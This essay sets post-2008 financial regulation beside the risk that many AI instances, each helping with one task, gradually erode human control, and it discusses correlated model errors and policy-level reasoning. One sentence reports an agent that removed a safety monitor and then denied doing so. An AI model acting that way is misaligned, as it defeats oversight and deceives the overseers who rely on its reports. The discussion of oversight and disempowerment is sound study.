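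Large banks had much more capital when the pandemic hit than in 2007, and they got through it without a wave of failures. This counts in favor of the reforms, but governments also paid wages and guaranteed loans on a huge scale, so it is hard to tell how much the reforms helped. On 11 March 2020 the Financial Policy Committee cut Britain's countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending. The Federal Reserve could not do the same because its buffer was already at zero. Kress and Zhang cite the pandemic as an example of regulators neglecting risks that change over time.

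The British shock of September 2022 also began outside the banks. Many pension funds had invested in long-term government bonds with borrowed money. When the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, bond prices fell sharply and lenders demanded more collateral. The funds sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands. This was the same spiral as in the banking example. The Bank of England stopped it by promising to buy bonds, and bought about £19 billion of them in under three weeks.

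In 2018, four years before the spiral, the Financial Policy Committee, which looks at risks across the whole financial system, pointed out that someone needed to monitor borrowing by such funds. But it had no power to give the funds orders, and it underestimated how far and how fast bond prices could fall. After the spiral, it recommended that the funds hold enough collateral to survive a rise in bond yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

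The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 looks at first like a case of poor supervision of a single bank. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance. Examiners could see both facts in the bank's own books. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

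Yet the authorities were worried enough about other banks to guarantee all of the failed bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones. Many banks held similar bonds, and American banks together had unrealized losses of about $620 billion on their securities at the end of 2022. Kress and Zhang also stress that the failed bank's uninsured depositors were likely to act alike. Many were technology companies that had the same investors and heard the same rumors.

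The failure also exposed a weakness in the liquidity rules of Basel III, which require banks to hold assets they can sell quickly. In *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*, Ni (2026) reports that Travis Hill, chair of the American deposit insurer, concluded from the failure that banks can't always sell securities fast enough to pay depositors who leave. Hill suggested that banks might count their ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve toward the requirement, but acknowledged that they are reluctant to do so because borrowing there makes them look weak.

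### Are the new tools mostly bigger versions of the old ones?

Kress and Zhang, two law professors who used to work at the Federal Reserve, argue that the rules adopted after 2008 still focus mostly on individual banks. Basel III raised the common equity that banks must generally hold from an implicit 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, but regulators still calculate each bank's requirement from its own balance sheet. The liquidity rules also treat each bank separately, and could even hurt the system, because a bank that must protect its own cash may stop lending to others who need it, like Bank 2 in the two-bank example.

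They think surcharges, the countercyclical buffer and mortgage rules come close to being macroprudential. They fully accept the label for limits on how much a bank can lend to any one counterparty, and for central clearing, in which a single institution stands between buyers and sellers so that one trader's default does not directly hit the others. They also agree that the reforms made the financial system safer.

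Their best example is Archegos, an investment firm that managed one family's fortune. Several banks had lent it money to bet on the same few shares, and when it collapsed in 2021 they lost more than $10 billion in total. Each bank knew its own exposure but not how much Archegos had borrowed elsewhere. A higher capital requirement would have helped the banks absorb the loss but would not have revealed the shared bet.

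One reply is that the label matters less than the result, since, as Crockett said, both approaches can use the same tools. Higher capital reduces forced selling, which protects other banks whatever the regulator's aim. This is a good argument for higher capital requirements, but it does not address Archegos, or Wagner's two banks that become safer individually but more likely to fail together. Kress and Zhang want stress tests that include banks' reactions to one another, closer oversight of shared exposures and, ideally, a single American regulator responsible for financial stability.

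Malz, a former Federal Reserve official and risk manager, has similar doubts but wants fewer special tools. Malz argues that regulators would need unrealistically detailed knowledge of the financial system to use them well, that crises are extremely hard to predict, and that nobody has firmly established that the indicators work. In Malz's view, banks also still have too little capital, and they take too much risk because they expect governments to rescue them. Malz would fix those two problems first and then see which other tools are still needed.

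The record of the credit-to-GDP gap supports the first part of this argument. But some of the tools, such as a permanent loan-to-value limit, don't depend on forecasts, and there is fairly strong evidence that these limits slow household borrowing. Better-capitalized banks would also not have prevented the shocks of 2020 and 2022, which came from hedge funds, money market funds and pension funds. Malz could answer that those investors took risks because they expected central banks to step in, and each new rescue strengthens that argument.

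### The rules in late 2026

Europe and the United States have recently moved in different directions. National authorities tightened their policies on average in 2025, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's annual report, quoted in Newsquawk's *European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) Annual report*. Britain eased slightly in December 2025, when the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the Tier 1 capital that the banking system needs from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%.

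American regulators have eased their rules more. In November 2025 they relaxed the leverage limit for the largest banks. At the end of September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to change its stress tests (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in one test and 5 in the next, its averaged result is a fall of 4 points.

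Averaging makes requirements steadier but slower to respond when a bank becomes riskier. Public comment could expose errors in the models. It could also make banks more alike, if they all learn which assets lead to lower requirements under the models and buy those. Daníelsson and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2001 about publishing banks' combined positions.

On 25 March 2026, the Oversight Council voted unanimously to publish a proposal that would replace its 2023 guidance on designation (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026). The Council would first try to deal with a risky activity across all the companies involved, mainly through existing regulators. It would designate a single company only if that did not work and the expected benefits justified the costs. It would also have to estimate how likely the company was to get into serious trouble. The Council would interpret the law's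 phrase "threat" to financial stability as a threat of severe damage to the broader economy, which is a higher bar than in 2023.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes the proposal as largely a return to the Council's 2019 guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026), published in February, had already described the Council's general shift toward economic growth under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The proposal fits that shift because it treats regulation that holds back growth as a possible risk to financial stability.

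Supporters include the Investment Adviser Association, whose members could face designation and which considers it a tool of last resort. Opponents include Public Citizen, whose *Comment to FSOC* argues that the change would make it harder to designate dangerous companies. Both sides have a point about the proposal's effect, but a preference for regulating activities is compatible with macroprudential regulation, because a rule for all pension funds or all hedge funds can catch a common exposure that supervision of the largest one would miss. However, the Council can only recommend such a rule. Under the proposal it could ask a regulator to reply in writing by a deadline, but the regulator could still decline to act.

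The likelihood test is harder to defend, given what happened in banking. Before 2008, the usual measures of distress showed the least risk when the danger was greatest, so the test would probably clear a company near the peak of a boom. Its supporters can fairly answer that without the test, the Council could impose heavy costs on a company with almost no chance of failing.

In mid-July the Council was still considering public comments on the guidance, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that Treasury staff told the members on 29 September that the financial system remained resilient, and that the Council approved a budget of $9.3 million for the coming year at the same meeting.

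## What an AI handling one task can know about effects on human control

Governments set up the new financial authorities because a bank's own books do not show what other banks hold or how they will react. An AI instance usually has even less information. The table matches parts of the banking case to parts of the AI case.

| In banking | In the AI case | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
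| A bank | An instance working on one task | A bank lasts for years, an instance often for minutes |
| Its balance sheet | The request, its files and what the model learned in training | A balance sheet covers the whole bank, but a request may cover only a small part of a user's plans |
| Its risk measure, such as VaR | The instance's estimate of the harm its help could do | A supervisor can compare VaR with later losses |
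| The market prices it takes as given | The human work and oversight it assumes will continue elsewhere | Markets publish prices daily, but there is no such figure for human control |
| Its supervisor | The developer, which trains and tests the model | The developer also earns money when people use the model |

Banks and AI instances can both treat as fixed something that their combined actions change. A bank calculating its value at risk (VaR) takes market prices as given, although banks' combined sales move them. An AI instance helping one office replace its clerks may similarly assume that plenty of people elsewhere still know how to do the work. That is true for the first office but may be false once many others have replaced their clerks too.

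A bank chooses its own risks and keeps the profit, whereas an AI instance only does the work that a user has chosen to automate, and the user gets the saving.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

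To minimize harm, a model should respect firm safety limits and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions. To support human agency, it should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both aims are easier to apply to one user than to a society. Software that decides appeals may help a local council act but leave residents with nobody to talk to. If harm arises only after hundreds of councils have bought such software, it can't be foreseen from any single request.

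The Spec also contains red lines. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI committed to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and to not allowing uses such as "eroding participation in civic processes" (*Model Spec*, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the revision left the red lines unchanged. They cover all uses of OpenAI's models, so the company could in principle apply them to the combined effect of many tasks, but an instance that sees only one council's request can hardly do so. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that model behavior alone cannot deal with every risk from AI.

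If an instance did foresee a wider danger, it should, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help the user reflect. But OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. In March 2026 OpenAI had already explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for many people.

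Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. But even a model that followed the Spec perfectly could take part in a harm that no single user intended.

### How reasonable handovers could add up

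Kulveit and colleagues start from two ways in which people keep the economy, the state and culture working roughly in their interest. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also do it without intending to, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need people who earn money and pay taxes, so neither can neglect people completely. By the researchers' figures, labor's share of American GDP had been about 60% for more than a century when they wrote, and consumer spending was about 70% of GDP. Even brutal governments have depended on the people they ruled, which somewhat limited how badly they could treat them.

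AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike loses its force if the company can replace the strikers with AI. People who earn less from work have less money to withhold in a boycott. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

People can lose control of the economy without anyone intending it. Suppose a company lets AI choose its suppliers because AI does it faster and better. A competitor that requires human approval for every purchase loses business and eventually drops the requirement. Both companies' AI systems do what their users want, but neither company has decided how much of the economy people should run. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend.

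They describe three things that add to the pressure to replace workers with AI. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and obey safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, so the skills may disappear before the AI is ready.

People might keep their wealth, or even gain some, while having less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice because growth and incomes could look healthy throughout, much as banks' risk measures looked reassuring late in the housing boom.

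Separate decisions could combine in this way, but the argument does not establish that they will, or how many it would take. The pressure also varies between organizations. Competition can bankrupt a company that keeps expensive staff, but a council does not go out of business because another council is cheaper. Tight budgets may still push it in the same direction, more slowly.

### A thousand councils

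An example with invented numbers shows what an AI instance would need to know. Suppose 1,000 councils hear residents' appeals against their decisions, and each can save £50,000 by handing the appeals to AI. Human reviewers train on shared courses and move between councils. If too many councils stop employing them, the courses close, the reviewers find other work, and no council can still check the AI's decisions. Losing human review would cost the public £100 million in total. Nobody knows how many handovers would cause that loss, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely.

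Each handover then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one, so its expected cost is £100,000 (£100 million ÷ 1,000), twice what it saves. If all the councils go ahead, they save £50 million, but human review is certain to collapse, leaving the public £50 million worse off overall.

An instance could do this calculation if someone gave it the total and the odds. But one council's request contains only the £50,000 saving, a description of the appeals and perhaps some past cases. On those facts the sensible answer is to help and to make sure the software treats residents fairly. If copies of one model handle all the requests, they will probably all answer this way.

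It would also help to know how many councils had already handed over their appeals without a collapse. The last column of the table assumes that the councils share the losses from a collapse equally.

| Handovers so far | Chance that the next is decisive | Expected cost to everyone | Expected cost to the council itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | £100,000 | £100 |
| 500 | 1 in 500 | £200,000 | £200 |
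| 900 | 1 in 100 | £1 million | £1,000 |
| 990 | 1 in 10 | £10 million | £10,000 |
| 999 | Certain | £100 million | £100,000 |

Each harmless handover makes the next one more dangerous, because it leaves one fewer number at which the collapse could come. Someone who relied on experience would conclude the opposite, and after 900 handovers without trouble would think the next one very safe. Bankers who relied on records from years of rising house prices made a similar mistake.

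Even without ignorance, self-interest could lead a council to go ahead. If it knew all these figures but cared only about its own budget, it would do so in every case in the table except the last. At the start, it would save £50,000 at an expected cost to itself of £100.

Refusing every such request is not a safe rule either. Suppose there is a 60% chance that human review would survive any number of handovers. The expected cost of each handover then falls to £40,000, which is less than the saving, so an instance that refused would waste public money. If human review had already collapsed, refusing would not prevent any loss.

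### Information, incentive and authority

Economists have attributed the inaction before 2008 to a lack of information, bad incentives and a lack of authority, and an AI instance handling one task faces some version of all three problems.

Some of the missing information exists outside the task. An instance that can search the web might find out how many councils have already automated their appeals, and a developer could count similar requests in its own records, though not in its competitors'. But nobody knows the odds of a collapse. A model may have learned during training the general argument about gradual handovers, and it can guess that other councils are asking for the same thing, so it can suspect a problem without being able to say how large it is.

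An AI handling one task often cannot see even its own user's situation clearly. OpenAI noted in 2025 that when a company builds a product on an OpenAI model, the model cannot know whether anyone other than the company is using the product, or what that person does with the answers.

Much of this limitation comes from the task, not the model. If a government ministry asked the same model how many councils could automate appeals before human review was at risk, the request would be about the councils' combined effect. The model could look up how many reviewers there are and how many students the courses need to stay open, though its estimate might still be poor.

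An AI instance has no bonus or shares to protect, but its developer earns money from use and may lose customers if its models often refuse. Developers also train models partly on which answers people prefer. A model could therefore learn to go along with requests more readily than it should.

If the council is likely to use another system when an instance refuses, the refusal matters less, but the handover is still harmful. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the council would use another system. Refusing then prevents the handover only one time in ten, so on average it avoids £10,000 of expected cost and gives up £5,000 of savings. Both figures are a tenth of what they would be if refusing always prevented the handover, so the cost is still twice the saving.

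The chance that another system will do the job can still change the decision if refusing has a cost of its own. Suppose a refusal always wastes £8,000 of the council's time. If no other system would do the job, refusing prevents £50,000 of harm, for a net benefit of £42,000. If there is a 90% chance that another system will do it, refusing prevents only £5,000 of harm on average, so it does £3,000 more harm than good. The reasoning is also partly self-fulfilling, because if every developer trains its models to think this way, another system will always be available. Developers are then in much the same position as the investors in Summers's example.

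Under OpenAI's Spec, an instance that knows enough to be worried can warn the council and suggest alternatives, such as having people review one appeal in ten, but it cannot make the decision for the council. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also has the model flag evidence that human oversight has weakened, but this concerns people's control over the model itself, not the effect of its work on local government.

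The limit is reasonable because an AI system that overruled a thousand elected councils to preserve human control would take decisions away from people. It would also be acting without knowing the odds.

### Could AI watch the whole system instead?

If an instance cannot see the total from inside one task, a developer or government could assign an AI system to monitor that total. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) examines this idea for finance and argues that AI suits microprudential work much better than macroprudential work. (Danielsson also co-wrote the 2001 warning about Basel II.) The paper suggests asking whether the AI has enough data, whether the rules stay fixed, whether its aim is clear, whether the authority it works for makes decisions on its own, whether anyone is responsible for its mistakes, and whether those mistakes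 could be catastrophic. The table applies four of these questions to finance and extends them to human control.

| | Examining one bank | Protecting the financial system | Protecting collective human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Plentiful | About one crisis year in 43 for a typical OECD country | No past case of losing control to AI |
| Rules | Mostly fixed | Change, and banks adapt to them | Mostly unwritten, and users would adapt to them |
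| Aim | Fairly clear, such as detecting fraud | Broad, such as ensuring financial stability | Broad, and people disagree about it |
| Cost of a mistake | Usually small | Possibly a financial crisis | Possibly permanent |

Forty such countries would together have only about 40 crisis years in 43 years, many of them from the same international crisis. The details also change from crisis to crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann think it was practically impossible to identify the decisive role of subprime securities before 2008, because supervisors face an almost endless number of possible warning signs. Much of the relevant data stays inside individual banks, and even two departments of the same central bank may not be allowed to share theirs.

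People also change their behavior in response to rules, so past patterns stop being a good guide. If AI developers announced that their models would automate appeals for no more than 500 councils, those that had been in no hurry would rush to be among the first 500, and a forecast based on the earlier pace would be unreliable.

Part of this argument is out of date. Danielsson and Uthemann last revised it in January 2024 and described AI as very good at finding patterns but unable to reason as people do. The models of 2026 reason far better, so they depend less on past examples. Like an economist, a current model can understand a selling spiral without studying a thousand cases. AI can also enlarge the historical record. For example, economists have used language models to find bank runs in old newspapers. But runs from before 1935 do not show how today's hedge funds would react in a crisis,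 and better reasoning cannot replace figures that banks do not disclose.

Unclear aims are still a problem in financial oversight. In March 2026 the American Oversight Council was still proposing a new interpretation of what counts as a threat to financial stability. Human control is even harder to define. An AI system could try to protect the number of people in work, workers' share of national income, or people's power to reverse decisions they regret. A policy that replaced lost wages with generous public payments might protect incomes without protecting that power. Someone would have to choose between these aims before a system could monitor any of them.

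### Would good advisers warn people in time?

AI systems also give advice, which may be the best reason to doubt that people would drift into losing control. A wise adviser aligned with its user's goals would tell a council leader that many other councils were making the same choice, and explain what might follow. It could also help the councils draft an agreement to keep enough reviewers employed. Before 2008 the BIS gave general warnings in speeches to supervisors, whereas AI advisers could give a specific warning to everyone about to make the decision.

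But warning each council separately is not enough unless the councils can also make binding agreements with one another. If the other 999 councils hand over their appeals, a council that heeds the warning gives up £50,000, and the chance of a collapse is still 99.9%.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of difficulty to spread. People might notice this and ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and then earn even more. Their argument is strong for companies competing across borders but weaker for councils, because a national government could require all councils to employ a minimum number of reviewers and divide the cost.

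Advisers would also have to warn at the right moments. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 handovers are dangerous. If advisers warned about 9 of those and 5% of the harmless ones, they would give about 500 false warnings along with the 9 correct ones, and users would soon stop listening. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that any attempt to monitor every threat to the financial system would produce mostly false alarms.

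They also point out that AI earns people's trust on routine work, where it does best, and that people may then rely on it for problems it handles less well. They add that if people cannot follow its reasoning, taking its advice may differ little from letting it decide. A council that does whatever its adviser recommends has handed over the decision, even when the advice is to keep human reviewers.

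*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), by Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the idea that people would let all this happen. Jedlička found that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so in both, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have argued over new technologies, organized for and against them, and changed how they developed. Drawing on the historian Roland, Jedlička argues that an invention creates an option and people decide whether to use it.

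Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. The example given is a panic that ruins a sound bank, but most American banks that had runs over false rumors or confusion survived. The broader point still holds, because if enough people came to fear losing control to AI, they could slow its use long before the danger was certain.

The criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressure to hand over work in more detail than any resistance to it. But they also discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation, and argue that these weaken as companies and states come to need people less. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since people have the most power to resist early on, when little harm is visible. Some of the social forces that Jedlička lists, such as people's attachment to AI systems and the difficulty of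 reversing established choices, would also deepen dependence. In the councils example, residents angry about AI decisions could demand their human reviewers back, but councils could rehire them only while people still knew how to do the job.

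## What follows when one model makes the same judgment in millions of cases

Banks before 2008 had different owners, managers and histories, but they became alike by buying the same securities and using similar risk models. Copies of an AI model are alike from the start because they share the dispositions the model acquired in training. If one copy misjudges a certain kind of request, the others probably will too. But a developer can correct the model for everyone who uses it, whereas no regulator could change how every banker thinks.

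Errors that coincide can be dangerous even if they are no more frequent. Suppose copies of a model advise 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital has a 5% chance of getting bad advice. If the errors are unrelated, about 50 hospitals get bad advice, and almost never more than 75. If the copies always err together, there is a 95% chance that no hospital gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 50 either way, but a country can cope with 50 badly advised hospitals far more easily than with 1,000. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call such shared weaknesses "monoculture collapse". They warn that AI agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together, much as Crockett warned about banks.

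### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies helps only if those models go wrong in different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers. In one dataset, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. On average, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

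Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did models built on the same base. But when models were more accurate, their mistakes were also more alike, even if different companies had built them on different designs. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

The researchers also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Part of that gap would exist even if the models made no errors, because the employers were filling the same job and a weak applicant should do badly with most of them. Kim and colleagues mention an argument by Peng and Garg that applicants can gain on average when employers share a model, because employers still hire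 about as many people and those who get offers have more to choose from.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a later paper by Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the study, and two colleagues, raises a serious objection to this kind of measurement, which is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, with no other connection between their errors, and half the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 30% of the time, so if all questions were equally hard, both would be wrong on 9% of them. Because difficulty varies, both are wrong on 13%, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.19.

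When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in two large datasets, most of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative. They also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity. When they examined only OpenAI's models, the correlation disappeared because the adjustment treated questions that all the models got wrong for a shared reason as hard questions. The correlation returned when they added models from other companies. They concluded that they could not tell from the data how much of the similarity was real.

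The cause of shared errors hardly matters to the people affected, since every model may misjudge a case that is hard for all of them, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. If most shared errors occur because the cases are hard, buying a second company's model will not help much, while sending hard cases to people might.

### What ten copies are worth

Copies of the same model can give different answers because the model's output is partly random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this randomness reduces shared errors. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, trade in a prediction market, where traders bet on answers and the price reflects their combined opinion. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer.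 The copies' errors still had a correlation of about 0.70.

A simple formula shows how little ten such opinions are worth. Let *N* be the number of copies, ρ the correlation between their errors, and *n* the number of independent forecasters whose average would vary as much as the copies' average does. The variance formula for a bank's loans also applies to forecasters' errors, and it gives

*n* = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

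With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, *n* is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. As *N* grows, *n* approaches 1 ÷ ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 10 copies are worth | 100 copies are worth | A million copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The experimental results matched the formula. With 5 to 40 copies, the effective number of independent forecasters stayed at 1.4 to 1.5. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The correlation between four model families averaged 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. Telling each copy to play a different role, such as a skeptic, brought a similar improvement without reducing accuracy.

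Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times as large. This is fairly strong evidence for those models, although the questions had only two answers, and their focus on popular misconceptions may have raised every correlation.

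Newer and stronger models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for the difficulty of these questions hardly changed the correlations between leading models, which counts against Jo and colleagues' explanation in this case. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent judges on a reading task.

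Hossain and colleagues also tried preference training on three small models and found that their errors became slightly less correlated. This does not refute the earlier result, because the training was very brief and the study mostly compared different models, while Begin and colleagues compared copies of a single model. Preference training could make a model's copies more alike without making the model more like other models.

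### When all the traders are AI

Shared judgment is useful when it is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used simulated financial markets to study shared judgments, both right and wrong. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap and compared the rest. The more capable two models were on general tests, the more closely the rest of their trades matched. Being made by the same company made no significant difference.

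Averaging even a large number of such models would still have left about half the variance of a single one. But the link with capability is less certain than it would be with 21 unrelated pairs, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them.

The researchers then ran a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the others were copies of one AI model. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With this information, copies that made similar judgments corrected mistakes faster.

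In another version, every AI trader received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the reported value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. When all the traders were AI, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. After one of the jumps in value, for example, many copies sold when they should have bought.

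The experiment shows that adding more AI traders can make a market better or worse, depending on whether their shared information is true. It does not show that AI traders are more gullible than people, because it included no human traders. Each market also used only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mix of models would have resisted the false comments better.

### Nobody has tested this for human control

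None of these researchers tested judgments about human control. Their questions mostly had a known right answer, and the copies or models all answered the same ones. In real use, copies handle similar requests from different organizations, and small differences between those requests might make the copies' errors less alike. But a model that has never learned to consider combined effects will miss them however the requests differ.

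Models might also disagree more about values than about facts. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that models relied on different moral principles when answering a moral psychology questionnaire, and that these differences grew as models became more capable. But when Hossain and colleagues asked their three leading models which of two answers people had preferred in a dataset about safety, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, even higher than on general questions. We can't tell from either result whether models would overlook the same threat to human control.

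*PowerBench* (2026) may be the closest existing test. It measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on who asks, in which language, and whom the request affects. It does not measure whether power ends up concentrated. It also focuses on people who seek power, whereas in gradual disempowerment each user may only want to save time or money.

A better test would need cases with known right answers. Researchers could simulate a country and decide in advance how many handovers of work to AI its hospitals, courts and tax offices can survive. They could then write several hundred ordinary requests from these institutions and give them to many copies of several models, and to human officials for comparison. Some copies would see only the request, while others would also learn how many institutions had already handed over the same work. If the informed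 copies chose much better, the main problem would be missing information. If they chose just as badly, the main problem would be poor judgment. The researchers would also count how many institutions had lost the ability to work without AI, since scores for individual answers would not show this.

### Choosing a rule for every copy

A bank deciding whether to sell has to guess what other banks will do. A copy of an AI model can more reliably predict what other copies will do, because copies that face the same kind of request will probably respond in the same way. It can therefore consider what would happen if every copy helped with that kind of request.

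*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are probably curious or asking for safety reasons, so Claude should answer. But Anthropic says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse its help. It adds that thinking in terms of policies can also help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

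This exercise is mainly about what different users might intend. In the councils example, all 1,000 councils have good intentions, so considering their intentions would not reveal a problem. The model would also have to assess how helping all of them would affect the country.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to consider the combined effect of many similar acts. In one of his examples, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the current in machines attached to a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

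Some losses of human control might build up in this way. Suppose each government office that automates its work makes citizens very slightly less able to understand how they are governed. A model that estimated the harm from each office's request separately would get almost zero every time. Parfit's argument applies more easily to AI than to people. A torturer can object that he is not responsible for what the others choose, but a developer cannot say this about copies of its own model, because it trained them all at once.

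The comparison does not prove that helping is wrong. The torturers' acts do no good, but automation can save money and improve services, so the combined benefits of all the cases count too.

An invented example shows how a rule for all copies can do better than separate judgments. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals would save £100,000 a year by letting AI read its X-rays without doctors. New doctors can learn to read X-rays only at hospitals where doctors still read them, and the training needs at least 200 such hospitals. If the training ends, the country loses £200 million a year.

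| Rule for every copy | Hospitals that hand over the work | Saving | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 1,000 | £100 million | £200 million | −£100 million |
| Help nobody | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Help three hospitals in four, at random | About 750 | £75 million | Almost certainly £0 | +£75 million |

Under the last rule, the copies do not have to communicate, and the chance that more than 800 hospitals hand over the work is only about 1 in 12,000. A hospital would reasonably resent losing such a lottery, and a model that secretly ran one would be making a decision for the country. A fairer rule would be to advise every hospital to have doctors keep reading some of its X-rays. The developer or the health service could set either rule openly, so that the copies would not have to invent it.

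### Rivals, unknown totals and shared mistakes

The rule works only if the copies handle enough requests. Suppose the model serves 400 hospitals and competitors serve the other 600. If its copies decline 200 requests, and those hospitals do not switch to a competitor, the training survives. If the model serves only 100 hospitals, declining every request leaves at most 100 with doctors, so the training ends anyway. A model with a larger share of the market can protect more, but its mistakes also do more damage.

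A copy usually doesn't know its model's share of the market, or how many hospitals the training needs. It may not even know that it is working for a hospital. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* points out that instances do not share memory, and that many exist only briefly to do one part of a task without knowing where it fits. A copy asked to write code that sorts image files cannot tell whether doctors will still look at the images. Parfit's argument applied to people who know the combined effect of their acts and expect enough others to act the same way.

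The AI developer Anthropic says it can see patterns across many conversations that a single one may not reveal, but its records do not show how many doctors a country needs to train.

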